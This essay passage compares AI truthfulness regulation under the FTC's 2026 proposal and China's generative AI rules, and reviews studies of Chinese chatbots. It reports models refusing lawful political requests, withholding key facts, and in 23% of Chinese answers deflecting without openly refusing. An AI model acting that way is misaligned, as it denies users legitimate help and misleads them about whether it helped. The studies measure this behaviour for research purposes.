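The FTC's priorities on severity are almost the reverse of those in *Truthful AI*. Its proposal would not cover a chatbot that told users the Earth was flat because of a technical fault, but might cover a developer that quietly trained its chatbot to sound slightly less certain about the causes of crime. The FTC's reason is that deception law concerns broken promises, which even a small deliberate lie can break. As a result, the proposal does little about plain falsehoods that people of all politics would agree to penalise, and directs attention to small adjustments that they would dispute.

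*Truthful AI* and the FTC also differ on whether a chatbot may decline to answer. *Truthful AI* would nearly always allow it. The FTC says a system could be deceptive if it aims to avoid controversial topics and the company does not disclose this. A developer that wanted to keep its chatbot out of politics would therefore have to say so prominently. That is easy to do, but *Truthful AI* would generally protect silence without requiring disclosure.

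Disclosure also differs from a caveat. A chatbot that says "most economists disagree with me" gives the user a fact about the dispute. To satisfy the FTC, a company has to tell users that its system is not designed to give the best answer, which it cannot honestly say if it believes the system does give the best answer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF call the requirement a forced profession of belief and contrast it with the disclosure of facts, such as what data a model was trained on.

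The measures' strongest feature is the right to appeal. If the FTC charges a company with deception, it must prove its case, and the company can appeal an adverse order to a federal court whose judges the president cannot dismiss. A contractor can challenge the termination of its contract. These protections are stronger than those a new truthfulness body would have offered at first, but they help only companies willing to contest the government's actions. The three groups cite an old Supreme Court ruling that official threats can suppress speech even when the officials have no power to punish anyone. A company with large federal contracts may prefer to retrain its chatbot before anyone accuses it of anything, and then there would be no case for a court to review.

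Dividing the work among dozens of agencies gives less protection than it appears to, because they all answer to the same president and follow the same guidance. If that guidance is biased, every agency can apply it faithfully and reach the same biased result. The five evaluators in the earlier calculation were linked in a similar way, since one government appointed them all.

### Presidential control and the evidence of capture

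For most of the FTC's history, presidents had less control over it because of a law, upheld by the Supreme Court in 1935, that let them dismiss commissioners only for serious failings such as neglect of duty. In 2025 Trump dismissed Democratic commissioners including Rebecca Slaughter, who sued to keep her seat in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court decided the case in the same week that the FTC published its AI proposal. Its ruling allowed the president to fire commissioners without cause, as Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Blog Updates (June 29-July 3, 2026)* (2026) reports. The president could now fire a commissioner for voting against his wishes, even if she did so because she thought the FTC was pursuing only his opponents.

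The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has tied the proposal to the White House's agenda. In the announcement, he said that public comments would help produce a final policy that "advances President Donald Trump's goal" of American dominance in AI. This aim is openly political, but it is not an order to favour one party's view of the facts. Other FTC conduct also suggests political aims. Techdirt, a website very hostile to Ferguson, reported in June 2026 that the FTC had sued a transgender health nonprofit a month after a federal court found that the agency's investigation of the organisation violated the First Amendment.

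The proposal's choice of examples is also suggestive. According to CyberScoop, its footnotes mention Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration over military uses of AI, more than half a dozen times. That count proves little by itself, because PPC Land describes several of the references as evidence about marketing and how people use chatbots. The omission of Musk's interventions in Grok is more telling. He has publicly admitted intervening when Grok's answers upset him, which is a clear case of an owner steering a model. The FTC was looking for such cases, yet it mentions Grok only to quote an advertisement that calls it "truth-seeking".

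This record supports the objectors' third premise, that powerful people will try to control the verdicts, and their expectation that officials concerned with accuracy will turn to race, sex and the reputation of presidents before trivial subjects such as hats. But the political purpose was present from the start, in the title of the July 2025 order, whereas Evans and colleagues feared that a well-meant evaluator would change slowly through friendly appointments and precedent. The American record is therefore better evidence of what happens when politicians write an accuracy rule for their own ends than of what would happen to a careful rule they inherited.

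It provides even less evidence for the fourth premise, that verdicts will be hard to undo. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order it had imposed only a year earlier on Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* presents this as part of a move away from enforcement that might burden AI companies. A future Commission could abandon the accuracy policy just as quickly. That would reassure anyone who fears a permanent party line, but it also suggests that companies could face a different idea of accuracy after each election.

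The FTC's policy was still a proposal in mid-September 2026. PYMNTS reported after the comment period closed that the FTC had not said when it might issue a final version. There are no rulings under the policy yet, so nobody can apply Evans's percentage test of capture to the evaluator.

Researchers could look for an effect on chatbots without waiting for a ruling. They could put mirror-image questions about race, sex and recent presidents to versions of the same models from before and after July 2025, and compare the models that companies sell to agencies with those they sell to everyone else. A shift towards the administration's positions would not by itself show that the rules caused it, since companies might have changed their models for commercial reasons or because the old answers were wrong. Researchers would also need to check whether the shift was larger at companies that depended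 on federal contracts, and whether the evidence on those subjects had also changed.

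## China's accuracy and content rules for chatbots

In China, a chatbot that could influence public opinion must go through a state-supervised assessment before its launch. The rules require its answers to be both accurate and politically acceptable, listing these duties together, and companies test for both with the same bank of questions. Of the systems discussed in this dispute, China's is the closest to the evaluator that objectors fear. But Chinese officials never tried to build the narrow standard that Evans and colleagues propose, so the case is limited evidence about how that standard would work.

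### How the accuracy duty became weaker

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. Article 4 of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), as translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, says that generated content "shall be true and accurate". Taken literally, this was much stricter than a rule against negligent falsehoods, because even an error that no AI system could have avoided would break it. The same article required content to reflect the Socialist Core Values, an official list of virtues such as patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also banned subversion, separatism, false information and anything that might upset the economic or social order. If a chatbot gave a forbidden answer, its provider had three months to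 retrain the model to prevent a repeat.

The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. It no longer demanded that every sentence be true, which no developer could have guaranteed. Providers need only take "effective measures", depending on the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable. The ban on false information became a ban on "fake and harmful information", which seems to permit harmless mistakes. The final version also dropped the three-month deadline, but providers must still stop illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities.

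The political duty did not weaken in the same way. Providers must uphold the core values, and the list of forbidden content now includes anything that harms the nation's image, which a true statement can do. A chatbot that gave an accurate but embarrassing figure for youth unemployment might break that rule, while one that gave a flattering false figure might break only the weaker duty to improve accuracy.

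### The test before launch

Article 17 of the measures requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the CAC. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites official figures showing that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

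Providers may run the assessment themselves or hire an outside firm, and senior managers sign the report. For the questions and pass marks, providers use a technical standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which China's national cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups, beginning with violations of the core values. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei were among the companies that helped draft it.

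| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% pass |
| Whether the chatbot refuses forbidden questions | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers permitted questions | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the risks |
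| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the risks |

Providers also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they should update weekly, and screen what users type. A user who enters forbidden material three times in a row, or five times in a day, can lose access.

The question bank gives far more weight to politics than to accuracy. It must have at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks under the core values, or 400 in all, though these risks include obscenity and "false and harmful information" as well as political content. Gross inaccuracy is a single risk that applies mainly to sensitive services such as medical advice, and it requires only 20 questions. If a bank of 2,000 questions contained exactly these minimums, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 200 questions on the core values and 10 on gross inaccuracy. A chatbot could get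 all 10 wrong and lose only one percentage point, but if it failed more than half of the 200, it would fail the whole test.

The standard also defines accuracy partly as agreement with other people, requiring providers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This makes no difference for settled facts such as the boiling point of water, but on disputed questions it could make chatbots repeat a common error, as in the leeches example. The problem is worse in China because the state heavily influences which opinions look mainstream.

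The limit on refusals also removes the freedom to stay silent that Evans and colleagues would nearly always allow. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot that refused to answer on all of these would fail, so it must answer at least some of the questions without harming the image of the state.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on TC260-003, has applied since 1 November 2025. It keeps the 90% pass rate in its main text and moves the question banks and refusal rates, with the same figures, to an appendix of reference methods. Although the draft had called for true and accurate content more than two years earlier, the standard still sets no pass rate for accuracy. Assessors only read the provider's documents to see whether the provider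 has technical measures for improving accuracy.

It is hard to know how closely companies follow these rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts in its overview *Translation Snapshot* that firms rushing to release new models will always heed the standards. But the CAC does check compliance. Pan and Xu describe official audits of how models answer politically sensitive questions, and a campaign from April to July 2025 in which companies improved their filters for such material.

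### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, some from 2023 and some from 2025. They asked 145 questions on Chinese politics, drawn from human rights reports, Wikipedia pages the government had blocked and events censored on social media, and put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations.

BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese and American models differed much less in how often they gave false or empty answers. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. By this measure, DeepSeek failed about 22% of the time, BaiChuan and ChatGLM about 8%, and the American models 6% to 10%.

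In these tests, Chinese models withheld facts much more often than they invented them. One model described internet censorship as lawful management that creates "a clean space" and never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, rejected that description on the grounds that it appeared in no official information. The plainest falsehood was a claim that Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, was a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. A narrow truthfulness standard would penalise that claim but allow most of the refusals and perhaps the "clean space" answer.

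However, a chatbot may refuse a question for reasons other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but some answers counted as refusals only because the model did not recognise the name. Pan and Xu therefore looked at 30 less sensitive topics and found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models, so general caution or weaker technology probably does not explain the whole difference. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested from before the 2023 measures, refused least, but it came from a university, which may explain its openness. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

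In the September 2026 preprint *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues asked ten models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, changing only the place names to set each request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about the invented country. For example, Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the request named Chinese cities.

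The four American models also refused more often when the request concerned China (22.9%, compared with 0%), so Chinese regulation cannot be the only reason models treat the country differently. When Liu and colleagues compared refusals of political and non-political requests across the two groups of models, the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they left out the two most permissive American models. The change within each model is stronger evidence.

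The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government (53.7% compared with 23.6%). Neither protecting the truth nor promoting the Party's opinions would be a reason to block a petition in the government's favour. Political scientists have found the same pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which tolerates much criticism but suppresses posts that could lead people to act together.

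The chatbots were less tolerant than that, refusing 42% of requests to express opposition that involved no organising. In a separate test in Chinese, three of the models correctly classified 95.2% of such criticism as harmless to public order, in the narrow sense that it did not mobilise anyone. So they could draw the distinction but did not apply it when deciding what to refuse. One plausible reason is that a company risks more by allowing a forbidden answer than by blocking a permitted one. A truthfulness standard could create the same incentive.

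Counting only open refusals can also miss much of the effect. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of answers avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. A user who receives a polite paragraph about official channels may not realise that the chatbot has turned her down.

### NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek

NIST (2025), the U.S. government's standards institute, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as American models did. The American models were three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that answers from one DeepSeek model, V3.1, agreed with misleading Party talking points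 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

NIST was not a neutral judge. Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the evaluation, and the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025) quotes the official announcement as saying that "American AI dominates". To produce its figures, NIST had to decide which political statements were misleading, so it acted as an official evaluator of AI speech, though its verdicts bound nobody. Pan and Xu found a difference in the same direction, which makes the direction believable, but the exact ratio deserves less confidence. In December, NIST (2025) ran another evaluation with more questions and a longer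 list of talking points, and its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

### Effects of training and effects of filters

Political restrictions can enter a chatbot in several ways. A model may learn the government's views from its training data without anyone intending it. A developer may train the model to refuse certain questions. Or the company may leave the model unchanged and filter questions and answers when people use the service. China's standards call for filtered training data, safety training and keyword checks, so a user who gets a refusal usually cannot tell which caused it.

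Whether a restriction comes from a filter or from training matters to the objectors' claim that verdicts on AI speech are hard to undo. A company can quickly switch off a filter, but a restriction in the model's weights remains in every downloaded copy, including those run in countries where Chinese law does not apply. TechRepublic reports that NIST found signs of censorship in DeepSeek weights run locally, outside the company's service, which suggests that training accounts for part of the effect. Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of training and filters in their experiments. Pan and Xu accessed the models through programming interfaces, but in manual tests they also saw whole conversations shut down and deleted, so their figures may understate the restrictions ordinary users experience.

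Waight (2026) finds that state-coordinated media can affect AI systems that the state does not regulate, because developers elsewhere train on the same text. Researchers have also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which do not need approval from Chinese officials, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English (reported in Osmonbekov 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). Even if China repealed its chatbot rules, this influence would continue for as long as developers used the old text.

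### Censorship by design and censorship by drift

Objectors can fairly cite the Chinese case as evidence that one set of criteria can apply to hundreds of AI services at once, that companies will do most of the work of applying them, and that the state needs no public trial of each statement. The measures require providers to accept complaints from users, but contain no procedure for publishing the reasons why a chatbot may not say something or for appealing the decision.

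The case is much weaker evidence that a narrow standard will turn into censorship. To show that, China would have had to start with a rule against plain falsehoods and later apply it to opinions. But the April 2023 draft listed the duty to reflect the core values first, ahead of the duty to be accurate. Zou and Zhang describe the final measures as particularly concerned with the safety and security of information content, and Pan and Xu treat them as an extension of a censorship system that had governed the Chinese internet for years. The government also didn't need to gain control of the evaluator through friendly appointments, because the evaluator was already doing what the government wanted.

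As the rules were drafted, officials weakened the accuracy duty but kept political control, which suggests that the state did not need a truthfulness standard for that. If they had deleted the word "accuracy", the models would probably still have refused the same questions.

An objector could reply that a country that built these controls for honest reasons would still give its next government a system it could use for censorship. Question banks, pass marks and filing before launch would work just as well with a list of political offences as with a list of severe falsehoods, so the new government would only need to change the questions. This is a good reason to deny ministers the power to write them. It does not show how often governments would make that change, and a government determined to censor could build the system itself, as China did.

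In a case of drift, by contrast, a country might set up an evaluator with a written duty to penalise only severe falsehoods, and for several years the evaluator might rule on claims like the one about the hat. Later, under the same law, it might begin to penalise chatbots for carefully saying that a higher minimum wage may reduce employment, while dismissing complaints about equally careful claims on the other side. Researchers who had submitted matching claims every year could date the change and see whether it followed new appointments. They would also need to rule out an innocent explanation, such as new studies that had settled the question.

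If a legislature openly amended the law to cover opinions, that would support the claim that a truth office makes censorship easier to introduce, but not the claim that an evaluator expands its own remit. No country has run a narrow standard for AI long enough to test either claim, so researchers would have to start with older regulators. They should choose these before learning how each one turned out, because a list of notorious examples would leave out every evaluator that stayed within its limits.
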